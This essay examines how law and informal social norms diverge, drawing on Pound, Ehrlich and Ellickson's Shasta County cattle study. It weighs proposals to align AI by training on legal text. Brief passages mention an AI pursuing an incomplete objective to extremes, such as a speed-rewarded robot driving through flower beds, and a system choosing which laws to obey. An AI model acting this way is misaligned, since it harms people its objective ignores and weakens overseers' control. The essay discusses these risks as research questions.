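# The gap between law and informal social norms, and what it means for teaching AI norms from legal text

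## Legal text, social norms and the ways they come apart

People in any society live under both laws and social norms. Legislatures, agencies and courts make and write down the laws, which the state enforces. Social norms are mostly unwritten, and friends, neighbors, colleagues and trading partners enforce them through praise, gossip, snubs and refusals to deal with someone again. The two sets of rules overlap a good deal (both forbid theft and assault, for example), but they also differ, and legal scholars and sociologists have studied the differences since the early twentieth century.

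Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, propose that these systems learn a society's norms from its law. Fieldwork on how people settle disputes gives reason to doubt this proposal. In the best-known example, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled their disputes by rules that differed from the law. How serious a problem this is for the proposal depends on how one defines law and norms, and on which kind of gap lies between them.

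### Legal text

Legal text means the statutes, regulations, court opinions and other official legal documents that a model can train on. "Codified law" is a common name for much the same thing. Strictly, a code is a body of statutes arranged by subject and excludes court decisions, but here "codified law" includes them. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges developed much of the law of contracts, property and accidents case by case, so a collection without their opinions would omit it. Opinions also describe what the parties did before they came to court, so they contain some information about ordinary conduct that statutes lack.

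Even this broad definition leaves out most of the documents lawyers handle. Private contracts, wills, demand letters and settlement agreements become part of legal text only when a court or agency reproduces them. A police officer's decision to let someone off with a warning usually does not appear in legal text.

### Social norms

A social norm is an informal rule that people in a group expect each other to follow and that they enforce by approval, disapproval or retaliation. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects 292,000 such rules of thumb, which crowd workers wrote about everyday situations, including "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

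In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential and exact account of social norms. She argues that a norm exists in a population when enough people know of a rule for a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it if two conditions are met. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people think you ought to follow it and may be ready to punish you if you do not. Someone who tips in restaurants because everyone does, and because the waiter and the other diners would think badly of them if they did not, is following a social norm. They would stop tipping if they moved to a country where nobody tips or expects a tip.

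A social norm has a pattern of conduct, shared expectations about that conduct, and usually some informal sanction. Neither a pattern nor a strong conviction is enough alone. Most people carry umbrellas in the rain, but this isn't a norm, because they do it to stay dry and would do it even if no one else did. A vegetarian who would refuse meat whatever her neighbors ate has a personal moral rule, which may or may not match a norm of her town.

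Bicchieri's two conditions also distinguish what people do from what they think ought to be done, and the two often differ. Many residents of a city may litter while almost all of them disapprove of littering, so an observer who inferred the norm from the amount of litter would get it wrong. Asking people only for their own moral opinions can mislead too. Forbes and colleagues had crowd workers label each action separately for how good or bad it was, how much cultural pressure people would feel about it, and whether it was legal. The workers thought people would feel strong pressure about some actions they judged morally neutral, and hardly any about some they judged good or bad. These labels are impressions of English-speaking North America, so they are weak evidence about any particular norm, but better evidence that people can distinguish the three questions.

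### Law in action and living law

The American legal scholar Roscoe Pound gave the gap its most familiar name in a 1910 essay, "Law in Books and Law in Action". The title contrasts the rules as written with what officials and citizens do with them. According to Decoux in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation of the essay with an introduction, people now invoke the essay more for its title than for its content.

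Pound opens with a scene from *Huckleberry Finn*. Tom Sawyer insists on digging a prisoner out with knives, because that is how prisoners dig in all the books. After hours of blisters and little progress, he picks up a pickaxe, calls it a knife, and carries on. Pound charged that lawyers likewise leave the old rule in the text, work by another one, and avoid admitting the change.

His cases came from the courts and police stations of his day. According to the textbooks, the law protected suspects from judicial questioning before trial, yet police and prosecutors interrogated suspects daily and sometimes brutally, at least when they were poor and had no lawyer. The law forbade married couples to arrange their own divorces, but couples divided their property out of court, agreed that one of them would plead cruelty, and got their decree. Juries often found for injured workers, whatever the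 doctrine of employer liability required, because jurors thought industry should bear the cost of its accidents.

The jury example matters most for anyone who hopes to learn from legal text. In such a trial, the judge read out the correct rule, the jury ignored it, and the record showed a case tried according to law. The record left out the rule the jury followed and made it look as if the written rule had decided the case.

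Pound argued against treating judging as mechanical deduction from fixed rules. He especially blamed the historical school, which drew those rules from old English decisions, and an extreme individualism that treated a worker and an employer as equals bargaining freely. He saw the gap as a fault in the law and wanted reformers to narrow it with better legislation and more attention to the social sciences.

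Eugen Ehrlich taught Roman law in Czernowitz, the capital of Bukovina, a province on the edge of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Romanians, Ruthenians, Germans, Jews, Armenians and others lived there under the empire's official law, but their customs often had little to do with it. Ehrlich called the rules people actually lived by "living law". Nelken (2008), in *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities*, quotes the standard definition, that living law "dominates life itself even though it has not been posited in legal propositions". Ehrlich's examples include young people who hand their wages to their parents and businessmen who do not insist that their debtors pay. He thought such rules grew up inside associations, his term for any lasting human group from a family to a profession, and he argued that law develops mainly there, more than in legislatures, law faculties or courts.

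Associations can enforce their rules without a judge. A passage that Kiss quotes in *Eugen Ehrlich's Work. The Living Law* describes how the other members gradually desert, avoid and exclude a member who breaks the rules. Statutes have less effect on daily life. Ehrlich wrote that many people never hear of them, and that many who do lack the money to sue or the confidence to face the authorities.

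Ehrlich argued against continental jurists who held that every judicial decision must follow logically from the state's written law. He thought they had mistaken one kind of rule for all of law. Most statutes contain what he called norms for decision, which courts apply once people are in dispute and which people who are getting along may ignore. To find the living law, he told researchers to read contracts and wills, then to observe people and ask them questions. He trusted contracts only to a point, because he had seen that parties copy clauses from form books and calmly accept harsh terms they never expect to use, while they bargain hard over the terms they mean seriously.

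The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen objected that Ehrlich had confused facts with norms, because the fact that people regularly do something does not show that they ought to. Ehrlich replied that he knew the difference, but Kiss finds that he never persuasively explained where the "ought" in living law comes from. Bicchieri's account partly answers this question for social norms, as distinct from law. It locates the "ought" in what members of a group expect and demand of each other, which a researcher can learn by asking them. These expectations and demands are still facts about the group, and the group may be wrong about what people ought to do.

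Readers often conflate Pound and Ehrlich, and Kiss separates them using a distinction from the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha. Pound wrote mainly about the gap between written law and what lawyers and judges do, and Ehrlich mainly about the gap between legal rules and what people in the community do. A big enough collection of court opinions would help with the first gap, because opinions show how judges read statutes, even if they reveal little about juries and police. It would help much less with the second, because most of the people concerned never go to court.

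Ehrlich called unwritten rules "law", which has caused a century of argument about the word. Here, "social norms" means unwritten rules, and "law" means official rules.

### Silence, conflict and non-use

Many legal theorists have assumed that law grows out of a society's norms and comes to reflect them, so that any gaps between the two are temporary or marginal. Tamanaha calls this the mirror thesis. *The Alignment of Law and Norms* (Edwards, 2015) reviews Tamanaha's case against it, which draws partly on his own experience on Yap, an island group in Micronesia. Yap had taken its state law from the United States, but its people ran their daily lives by their own customs and did not identify with the legal system at all. Edwards is more sympathetic to the thesis than Tamanaha is and expects law to drift toward norms unless something stops it, but both accept that some gaps last. There are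 at least three kinds of lasting gap, and each looks different in the legal text.

Silence is the gap where a norm governs conduct that the law doesn't address. Someone who cuts the line at a movie theater will get glares and probably a sharp remark, though in most places no statute determines who buys a ticket first. Someone who read every legal text would find no rule about it, correct or incorrect.

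Law and the accepted norm conflict when they set different standards for the same conduct. For example, the posted limit on a highway is 65 miles an hour, but traffic moves at 72, and other drivers flash their lights at anyone who keeps to 65 in the passing lane. Legal text contains a rule for this situation, but a newcomer who used it to predict what other drivers expect would be wrong. Law and norm also conflict when courts protect conduct that most people condemn. A speaker may have a constitutional right to insult mourners in the street, but nearly everyone who hears the insult will think the speaker should have kept quiet.

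Non-use is the gap that arises when people or officials rarely invoke a right or penalty that the law provides. Suppose a woman lends a friend $200 and he never pays it back. She could take him to small claims court and might well win. Instead she complains to mutual friends and does not lend to him again. The legal rule about loans correctly describes her right to repayment, but its wording doesn't show that friends almost never rely on it.

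One situation can involve two of these at once. The speed limit conflicts with the drivers' norm, and it is also an example of non-use when the police let everyone under 75 go by. Edwards thinks this kind of leniency explains why some gaps persist. Officials tend to act only when conduct exceeds what people will tolerate, which may be more than the statute allows. Most people are then never affected by the gap, so no one presses the legislature to amend the law. Similarly, when neighbors punish lawful but disapproved behavior themselves, the behavior stops and so does the demand for a statute against it.

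The norm is not always the better guide. Edwards warns that when a law usually goes unenforced, officials can still enforce it against minorities for things that everybody does, and that informal punishment can deprive people of rights that courts have granted them. The three terms describe where law and norms differ, which is not enough to decide which one to follow.

### How a language model learns from text

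A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model receives the beginning of a passage and produces a probability for each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. Forbes and colleagues trained their models of social norms with this standard objective, which treats the probability of a passage as a product:

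p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To predict well, a model has to learn regularities in what the text is about as well as in its grammar, and these can include norms. Some text states a norm outright, as when a judge writes that neighbors in the district customarily split the cost of a fence. A model can also learn a norm that no judge ever states, if many parties across a thousand opinions mention having talked to the neighbor before calling a lawyer.

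A model trained only on legal text cannot learn a norm that the text neither states nor shows. Two towns could have exactly the same statutes, regulations and court opinions but different norms about borrowing ladders. In one, a neighbor is expected to return a ladder the same day; in the other, a week is fine and asking for it sooner is rude. No one in either town has ever gone to court over a ladder. A model trained on the first town's legal text would be identical to one trained by the same procedure on the second's, because the data are the same. It would give the same answer about ladders in both towns, so it would be wrong in at least one. It might guess correctly in the other, perhaps by analogy with rules about borrowed property, but nothing in the text would distinguish the two towns. More legal text of the same kind would help only if some of it reflected the difference between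 their norms.

Developers usually follow this first stage with further training on examples or ratings of good behavior. The same limit applies if these come only from legal text, but it does not apply to writing in general. Forbes and colleagues drew their situations from the Dear Abby advice column, two Reddit forums and a collection of short stories, where people describe everyday conduct that rarely leads to lawsuits. Most current models train on large amounts of such writing. The problem is therefore greatest for a law-trained model, meaning one that relies mainly on legal text for its training overall or for its training in how to behave.

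## The case for learning a society's norms from its law

John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) sets out the proposal at length. Nay is affiliated with Stanford's center for legal informatics and is the founder and chief executive of the company Norm Ai. He begins with a problem in AI engineering and offers law as the solution.

### Goals that nobody can write down in full

A developer who wants a machine to act well has to tell it, in some form, which actions are good in which circumstances. Nay describes this as assigning a value to every possible pairing of an action with a state of the world. For an assistant that books travel or a car that drives itself, there are far too many pairs to list. Developers therefore write a reward function, a formula that scores the system's actions during training, and hope that high-scoring actions are roughly what people want. The formula covers only some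 of the things people care about, and training includes only a few of the situations the system will face later.

The omissions can cause harm. Nay quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a shorter version of the argument from 2025. If a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. A delivery robot that earns points only for speed will drive through a flower bed to save a second.

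Lawyers have long faced a similar problem. Two companies that sign a ten-year supply contract cannot foresee every strike and shortage, and a legislature cannot predict every case its statute will cover. So some people write directives in general terms, others interpret them in circumstances the writers never imagined, and the writers revise them when the results are bad. Nay argues that this process turns "opaque human goals and values into legible directives", and that centuries of practice have refined it.

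The case for learning norms from law depends largely on legal standards, tests such as "reasonable care" whose content judges fill in case by case, sometimes from custom. Nay contrasts standards with rules, such as speed limits. He compares a rule to an if-then line in a computer program, which needs no data but fails in situations its author did not foresee, and a standard to a machine-learning model, which generalizes from examples. Courts have supplied many examples of what counts as reasonable, usually with an explanation of why.

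A court opinion often describes the circumstances, what someone did, and whether it was lawful. These correspond to the state, action and judgment that the engineer needed at the start. Nay sketched how to turn opinions into training data when he posted his proposal on two online forums about the risks of AI. Each example would give the situation, the actions open to the person, the action the person chose, and whether the court found that it met or violated a particular standard. Lawyers would label a small set by hand, and software would use that set to label many more.

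### A worked example: fiduciary duty

Nay's main example is the law of fiduciaries, people such as investment advisers, trustees and company directors who act for someone with less knowledge or control than they have. A client cannot write a contract that covers every decision an adviser will make, so the law adds two general duties. The duty of care requires competence, and the duty of loyalty requires the adviser to put the client's interests first. The parties to an ordinary contract owe each other much less, and each may look after itself within the agreed terms even if the other loses by it.

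Nay sees the same imbalance between a person and a capable AI system. The system may have much more information than its user, who cannot list in advance everything it should and should not do. Nay compares the duty of care to the system's ability to do useful work, and the duty of loyalty to its faithful pursuit of the user's goals. He expects loyalty to become the harder problem as systems grow more capable.

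A rule in fiduciary law shows what Nay hopes a model could learn. Any gain a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the client unless they agree otherwise. An adviser who sees a chance to profit on the side therefore has a reason to tell the client and ask permission, since hiding the profit would not entitle the adviser to keep it. An AI system may have no use for the money, but from many such cases it could learn that an agent with a conflict of interest should disclose it and ask permission. Nay wants to use law as information in this way, and he treats enforcing law against AI systems or their makers as a separate subject.

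But fiduciary law is a favorable example. Advisers and directors keep records, employ lawyers and get sued, so courts have described their duties in detail. There is no comparable body of cases on what one neighbor owes another.

### Why law, and not surveys or ethics

A perfectly loyal assistant could still do harm if its user wanted to hurt someone. Nay therefore turns to public law for limits on what an AI system may do to everyone else. He calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the norms and values of the governed". He grants that law reflects who has held political power and is not a perfect summary of anyone's values, but he claims that the alternatives are worse.

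An AI could instead learn norms from what people do, or from surveys of their everyday moral judgments. Nay objects that much of what people do is wrong, and that nobody gave survey respondents authority over the rest of us. Their answers also go out of date and concern imaginary cases. He also cites Bicchieri on the difference between what people do and what they approve of.

Legislators have a stronger reason than survey respondents to get public opinion right, since they can lose their jobs by misjudging it. In this, Nay follows the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who treats legislation as a kind of combined opinion poll, in which legislators give more weight to the polls they trust. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests that legislators think doing both at once seriously risks an accident.

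The other alternative to law is moral philosophy. Nay argues that no ethical theory is precise enough to build from, that reasonable people disagree about which is right, and that there is no accepted way to choose one for everybody or to update it later. Legislatures amend statutes and courts revise precedents, so an AI system that followed the law could change along with it. Citizens who dislike a law can complain to a representative, which they cannot do with an ethics policy a company wrote for its own product. Companies also want law-abiding systems because they fear liability.

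This is a good argument about who should decide, but a weaker one for the claim that legal text accurately records a society's norms. Legislators face little electoral pressure to write down informal norms such as the rule against cutting in line. Even on subjects that legislatures do address, old statutes can remain law after public opinion has changed. Nay accepts part of this objection, but leaves open how to give more weight to the laws that best express current attitudes and how to allow for historical injustices that slowed some areas of law in catching up.

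### What forum readers objected to

Readers of the forum posts raised several objections. One noted that lying and making a child cry are legal, though an AI system ought to understand that people mind both. Nay agreed that there is room for ethics outside the law, and suggested that each user could choose an ethical framework for their own assistant. He thought that applying ethics to decisions that affect everyone would require something like an elected council on AI ethics whose rulings everybody accepted, which he considered impractical.

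His reply addresses disputes between ethical theories but doesn't handle the crying child well. Nearly everyone shares the norm against making children cry for no reason, so it is neither one user's preference nor a contested theory, and no legislature had to vote on it. In the 2025 article, Nay says that AI systems will need further ethical guidance where the law is silent, and that this silence is useful information. It is hard to see how a model would use it, since a legislature may say nothing about a kind of conduct because it approves, because its members cannot agree, or because neighbors already deal with the problem themselves.

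A second reader pointed out that nearly everyone who has written or applied a law was a human with a great deal of common sense and cultural background. An AI system might need much of that background before law was any use to it. Nay came close to granting this in another exchange. When someone objected that any very advanced AI would understand the law anyway, so his proposal would change little, he answered that much work remained, partly because many of the finer processes of law exist only in the minds of legal experts. If he is right, legal text does not contain all of the law, let alone all of the norms around it. Nay would supply some of what is missing by having lawyers rate models' answers.

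Other readers doubted that understanding was the hard part, because a system could learn exactly what the law requires without aiming to follow it. Another participant replied that specifying what people want is also a real problem, and that both deserve work. The readers' objection is serious, but it applies equally to a system that learns from novels, surveys or philosophy, so it is no reason to prefer those sources to law.

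One critic questioned the need for an official summary of values, since an advanced system could make its own from law, fiction and direct observation. The critic added that liberal democracies tend to put constraints into law and leave people to pursue their values within them. Nay answered that democratic law is far from perfect but that he knew of no other process that would win enough public support. The two were partly answering different questions. Public support for a procedure matters a lot when people disagree and someone has to settle the matter. But a system trying to find out what people value has no reason to ignore novels, and Nay does not ask it to. He wants law at the core, supplemented by other sources.

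### From a record of norms to a lower bound

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) claim less for law. In *Pile of Law*, they collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including court opinions, statutes, regulations and contracts. They wanted a principled way to decide what private or offensive material to remove from training data. Courts and agencies face much the same decision when they publish documents, and they often decide by context, for instance when a judge lets someone sue under a pseudonym. The dataset contains the results of those decisions, so Henderson and colleagues argue that a model can learn context-dependent norms directly from it. They think legal rules are a better starting point than researchers' ad hoc choices because the rules often come from public deliberation, though they do not claim that the rules are the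 best possible or that they all agree.

The claim is plausible for the norms it concerns, because officials applied those norms while writing the documents in the collection, so the text shows their choices. Neighbors who follow informal norms, such as lending each other ladders, don't produce documents like these.

The broadest recent statement comes from Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey by seventeen researchers in law, computer science and related fields. They use "legal alignment" for the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and they describe three ways to pursue it:

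- **The content of law.** A system follows the rules that would bind a human in its place. A coding agent that builds a website, for example, checks the license before it copies a photograph.
- **The methods of legal interpretation.** A system uses lawyers' techniques to read vague instructions, including instructions that are not laws. If its developer has told it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, it looks at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction.
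- **The structures of law.** Developers borrow legal arrangements for handling trust and delegation. An assistant with access to a user's bank account acts only within the authority it has, avoids conflicts of interest and asks when it is unsure.

Only the first of these depends on what particular laws say. A developer could adopt the other two and still think statutes are a poor guide to everyday norms.

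Kolt and colleagues give many reasons for the program, and two matter most here. The first is legitimacy. Companies now write most of the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, with little public input. In a working democracy, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. The second is concreteness. A company's document may contain an instruction to "uphold fairness", with a handful of scenarios to illustrate it. Judges have had to apply such ideas to real disputes, after hearing opposing parties argue about what they mean, and their decisions have accumulated as precedent. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that company documents are getting longer and more detailed. This narrows the law's advantage in concreteness but doesn't make the documents more legitimate.

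In their survey, Kolt and colleagues concede more directly than Nay that law often doesn't address important moral questions and "encodes only a small subset of a community's values". They therefore call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient.

Law can serve as a lower bound if it forbids fraud, theft and assault, even if it leaves out table manners, gossip and borrowed ladders. To serve as a record of a society's norms, it would have to cover most of them and describe them correctly. The survey treats law only as a lower bound, which is much easier to defend but gives up on law as the main way to teach everyday norms. A system that met this lower bound and had learned nothing else could break most of a town's informal rules without breaking the law.

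Even as a lower bound, law can be too strict. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers write many laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept, such as speeding to a hospital in an emergency.

### When law departs from custom on purpose

Legislators create some gaps between law and norms deliberately. In the early 1960s, many restaurants and hotels in the American South turned away Black customers, and many white residents expected them to. Congress outlawed the practice in 1964. For much of the twentieth century, police and neighbors in many places treated a husband's violence against his wife as a private matter. Legislatures later passed statutes meant to change how people responded.

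In either case, the local norm would have been the wrong thing for a model to learn, because people put up with the conduct and made trouble for anyone who objected. The new statutes were a better guide than the norm, and such cases are the best reason not to train AI systems on custom alone. Nay's general explanation, taken from the psychologist Joshua Greene, is that common-sense morality often fails when people make decisions about groups unlike their own. A survey of local opinion would reproduce that failure, especially where the group harmed is a small minority.

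The argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that law records norms. If Congress passed a statute to override what white southerners expected of each other, that statute was poor evidence of what they expected. Nay's phrase about democratic encapsulation makes more sense if it refers to the values a whole country endorses through its political process, which may differ from the norms people enforce locally. A model could learn those values from law and still learn little about local norms. A restaurant manager in Mississippi in 1964 needed to know both that the law required him to serve everyone and that some of his neighbors might punish him for it.

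Laws can also be unjust, and sometimes they enforce the prejudice that the corrective argument expects them to cure. In 1960 a Virginia statute made it a felony for a white person to marry a Black person, and local custom also opposed such marriages. Training a model on Virginia's legal text that year would have exposed it to the same prejudice as the surrounding culture. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, but in *Dred Scott*, in 1857, it had held that a free Black man whose ancestors had been brought to the country as slaves was not a citizen. Henderson and colleagues' dataset contains both opinions.

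Lawyers keep track of which precedents still hold, and a model could learn to do so too. This is an advantage of law over custom, since nobody keeps an official list of abandoned customs. But tracking precedents helps only after a court or legislature has rejected the old rule.

Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. They also accept that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and that systems that never resisted any law would create their own problems. Yet a system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, which is much of what made law attractive as a guide.

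One response they consider is to align AI systems with international human rights law, even where a country's own law violates it. That standard would have ruled out the Virginia statute. The answer would still come from law, but someone would have to decide that the treaty outranks the statute and then interpret the treaty's general terms. The history of *Loving* shows how much can depend on that interpretation. The justices relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. It had been part of the Constitution since 1868, but for most of the next century courts had read it as allowing bans on interracial marriage.

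## The case that neighbors live by unwritten norms: Shasta County

A model could learn a good deal about people's norms from legal text if people lived mostly by the law. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) examined whether they do by asking landowners in the foothills of Shasta County, California, what happened when a neighbor's cattle got onto their land. The landowners had clear rules for this and enforced them without going to court. Most knew the relevant law only roughly.

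### The farmer and the rancher

Ellickson went to the county to test an argument in economics known as the Coase theorem. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighboring farmer's crops. He concluded that if bargaining costs nothing, legal responsibility for the damage determines who pays but has no effect on how the two use their land.

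Suppose the cattle would eat $300 worth of crops a year and a fence would cost $200 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will build the fence because it costs less than the crops. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will build it for the same reason, so the fence goes up under either rule. If the fence cost $400 a year, nobody would build it under either rule.

Coase's theorem holds only if the neighbors know the law and can negotiate and sue for free. Coase knew that negotiating and suing are not free in real life. Some scholars who took up his theorem assumed that the costs would be trivial when only two people were involved. They expected a farmer and a rancher to find out who was liable and then strike a deal with that in mind, which legal scholars call bargaining in the shadow of the law.

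### A county with two rules

To test this, Ellickson needed a place where the rule about straying cattle varied. Most of Shasta County was open range, where an owner whose cattle strayed by accident onto unfenced land owed nothing for the damage. But since 1945 a California statute had let the county's elected Board of Supervisors "close" parts of the range. In closed range the owner had to pay for the damage, however careful he had been. By 1981 the county's map showed 28 closed areas. (The terms describe the law and not the landscape, and most ranchers in open range kept their herds behind fences anyway.)

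In 1973 the Board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. Cattlemen called the area "Caton's Folly", after John Caton, a supervisor who had voted for the change. In 1982 the Board refused to close another 96 square miles nearby, around Oak Run. Ellickson could therefore compare landowners before and after a change in the law, and on two sides of a legal boundary. He concentrated on the southern edge of Caton's Folly, a straight line across eight miles of varied country. None of the people who drew it lived nearby, so there was little reason to think that landowners on the two sides had differed to begin with.

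He conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural properties popular with retirees and people from the cities. He also interviewed judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, county officials and others who dealt with stray cattle. He checked what people told him against court files and aerial photographs.

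He found that Coase had been right about the outcome, since closing the range made no difference to the quality of the fences between ranches and farms. But neighbors ignored the law and used their own rules because learning and enforcing it cost more than most trespasses were worth. This reverses the usual explanation, in which neighbors bargain their way around the law because bargaining costs little.

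### An owner answers for his animals

The most important of these rules was that an owner is responsible for what his animals do, in open and closed range alike. One cattleman compared letting his herd eat a neighbor's grass to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that the neighbor's wife had cooked. Another rancher, who was also a lawyer, said that a cattleman had a moral obligation to fence, even in open range. Kevin O'Hara's cattle got through a broken fence and destroyed a neighbor's corn, and he insisted on paying because he felt responsible. He told Ellickson that the law had nothing to do with it. (O'Hara's name, like those of the other private citizens in the study, is a pseudonym.)

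The gap between this norm and the written rule depends on which side of the line the cow is on:

| | Written rule for accidental straying onto unfenced land | What neighbors expect | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open range | The owner owes nothing | The owner fetches the animal and makes up for serious damage | Conflict |
| Closed range | The owner must pay for the damage | The same, and the victim does not sue | Non-use |

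The written law also had exceptions that the table leaves out. Even in open range, an owner was liable if his cattle broke through a "lawful fence", which by statute needed at least three tight strands of barbed wire on posts no more than sixteen and a half feet apart. He was also liable if he drove the cattle onto the land on purpose, and owners of goats or pigs were liable anywhere.

### Who knew the law, and who used it

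Ellickson asked 25 landowners whether they lived in open or closed range, and 21 answered correctly. He thought this share was unusually high. A bitter fight over closing the range at Oak Run had ended about six months earlier, and he doubted that people anywhere else in the United States were paying as much attention to the distinction.

Their knowledge did not go much further. Landowners thought that cattlemen "have the rights" in open range and that victims have them in closed range, and few had heard of the exceptions. The two best-informed ranchers he met in open range did not know that a lawful fence would entitle a farmer to damages. He found nobody, layman or professional, who knew all the rules. The county's animal control officer and the state's brand inspector came closest, but neither had legal training or knew the court decisions on deliberate trespass.

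The lawyers, judges and insurance adjusters understood the law less well than the landowners in some respects. They generally thought that a livestock owner in closed range had to pay only if he had been negligent, which is the usual test in American accident law but was the wrong one here. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were. One adjuster believed the whole county was closed, and another thought "closed range" just meant fenced land. As a result, the adjusters were settling claims by rules that had little to do with the law.

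Hardly anyone turned to the law over straying livestock. In most years nobody sued in the county's courts over the damage the animals did or the cost of feeding them. The adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember one rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years. The district attorney from 1965 to 1979 could not recall prosecuting anyone for letting cattle stray onto private land.

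Landowners avoided lawsuits partly on principle. They told Ellickson that good neighbors don't sue, and about half of those he quotes on this lived in closed range, where they had the most to gain from suing. The sociologist Stewart Macaulay had already found a similar reluctance among businessmen in Wisconsin.

### Small losses and mental accounts

A landowner who found a stray cow in his field was supposed to telephone its owner and help get it back. The owner took the call as a favor, since the animal was valuable. A good neighbor came quickly, apologized and thanked the caller. If the cow had eaten only a little grass, the landowner overlooked the loss. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbor's stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, because waiting for the next roundup was easier than separating the animal from the herd. They almost never asked for repayment, even when they knew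 the law entitled them to it.

Ellickson gives two reasons for this tolerance. Thousands of deer jumped the fences every winter and ate the same grass, so people were used to small losses. And most people expected to cause damage as well as suffer it sooner or later, since even the ranchette owners had dogs that got loose.

Both neighbors can be better off if neither claims compensation when the other's animals trespass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each suffers five trespasses a year, each trespass does $20 of damage, and each claim costs the claimant $15 in time and fees. If neither claims, each loses $100 a year. If both claim every time, the compensation payments cancel out, but each also spends $75 on claims and so loses $175.

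With the same numbers, the arrangement could also break down. If one neighbor claims and the other doesn't, the first loses $75 and the second loses $200. Claiming saves a neighbor $25 a year whatever the other does, because each claim costs $15 and brings in $20. Two neighbors who thought only about this year would both claim, and both would do worse than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neighbors who expect to live side by side for decades have a reason to hold back, since the other can start claiming too, or tell everyone about it.

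When cattle always strayed in one direction, tolerance was unfair, so neighbors kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. The account also covered shared water, fence repairs, controlled burns and shifts at the volunteer fire department. A farmer who had lost grass to a rancher's cows might be content if the rancher had helped him with his water supply. If the account got badly out of balance, he was entitled to do something about it.

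People preferred to settle these accounts in kind. If your goat ate your neighbor's tomatoes, you were supposed to help replant them, because an offer of cash seemed cold. O'Hara had to work hard to get his neighbor to take money for the corn. Many years earlier, other cattlemen had scolded a rancher who paid a victim in cash, saying he had set a bad precedent.

Larry Brennan, who raised horses as a hobby, once stacked several tons of hay on an unfenced part of his land. Cattle belonging to Frank Ellis, a big rancher, ate it. Brennan put his loss at between $300 and $500. Ellis offered him hay from his barn, but Brennan declined. He thought he was partly at fault for leaving the hay unfenced, and he would rather Ellis owed him than the other way around. Brennan did not know that, by Ellickson's reading of the law, he had a strong claim because Ellis had deliberately let his herd roam over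 other people's land.

### From gossip to shooting cattle

When owners broke these rules, their neighbors first punished them with gossip. One resident got an apology from a cattleman after spreading word that he had been rude when he came to collect his strays. Gossip worked best on the old ranching families, who expected to stay and cared about the family name.

If gossip failed, some people took harsher measures. Two landowners told Ellickson that they had driven straying cattle to a place where the owner would have trouble getting them back. Six said they had threatened to kill an animal if it came again, though carrying out the threat would be a crime in California. Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. A rancher who had repeated trouble with a neighbor's bull told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official answered that he "would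 have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

The neighbors' norms were stricter than the law in some ways and more permissive in others. In open range, neighbors held cattlemen responsible for damage that the law excused. They also thought it fair to hurt a troublesome animal after warning its owner, though the law allowed them only to drive it off or, in some cases, to seize it and bill the owner for its care. In Mendocino County, a court convicted a fruit grower who had shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without warning the owner first.

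Complaining to county officials was a more serious step, and the old ranching families avoided it unless someone stole their animals. Asking for money was more serious still, and suing was the most serious of all. Ellickson found only one lawsuit over trespassing cattle in the area he studied, and it involved Frank Ellis.

Ellis had moved to the county in about 1973 and was running two to three thousand cattle at large by 1981. His cattle repeatedly broke through the fence of Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California with a twenty-acre ranchette. Heinz telephoned at first, as a neighbor should. Ellis's men chased the cows around the field to tire them out and left the fence broken. After more break-ins, Heinz seized three of the animals and fed them for three months without telling Ellis. He returned them when Ellis promised to pay, but Ellis then refused.

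Heinz sued for $750. Ellis countersued for $1,500 plus $10,000 in punitive damages, alleging among other things that Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled in December 1981. Ellis agreed to pay $300 in damages and $100 toward Heinz's lawyer, and his insurance company covered both. Neighbors thought neither man understood how things worked in the county.

Someone who studied the court files to learn how people in Oak Run handle stray cattle would read about Heinz and Ellis, but not about the families who telephoned, apologized and helped mend the fence.

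### Why close-knit groups might develop useful norms

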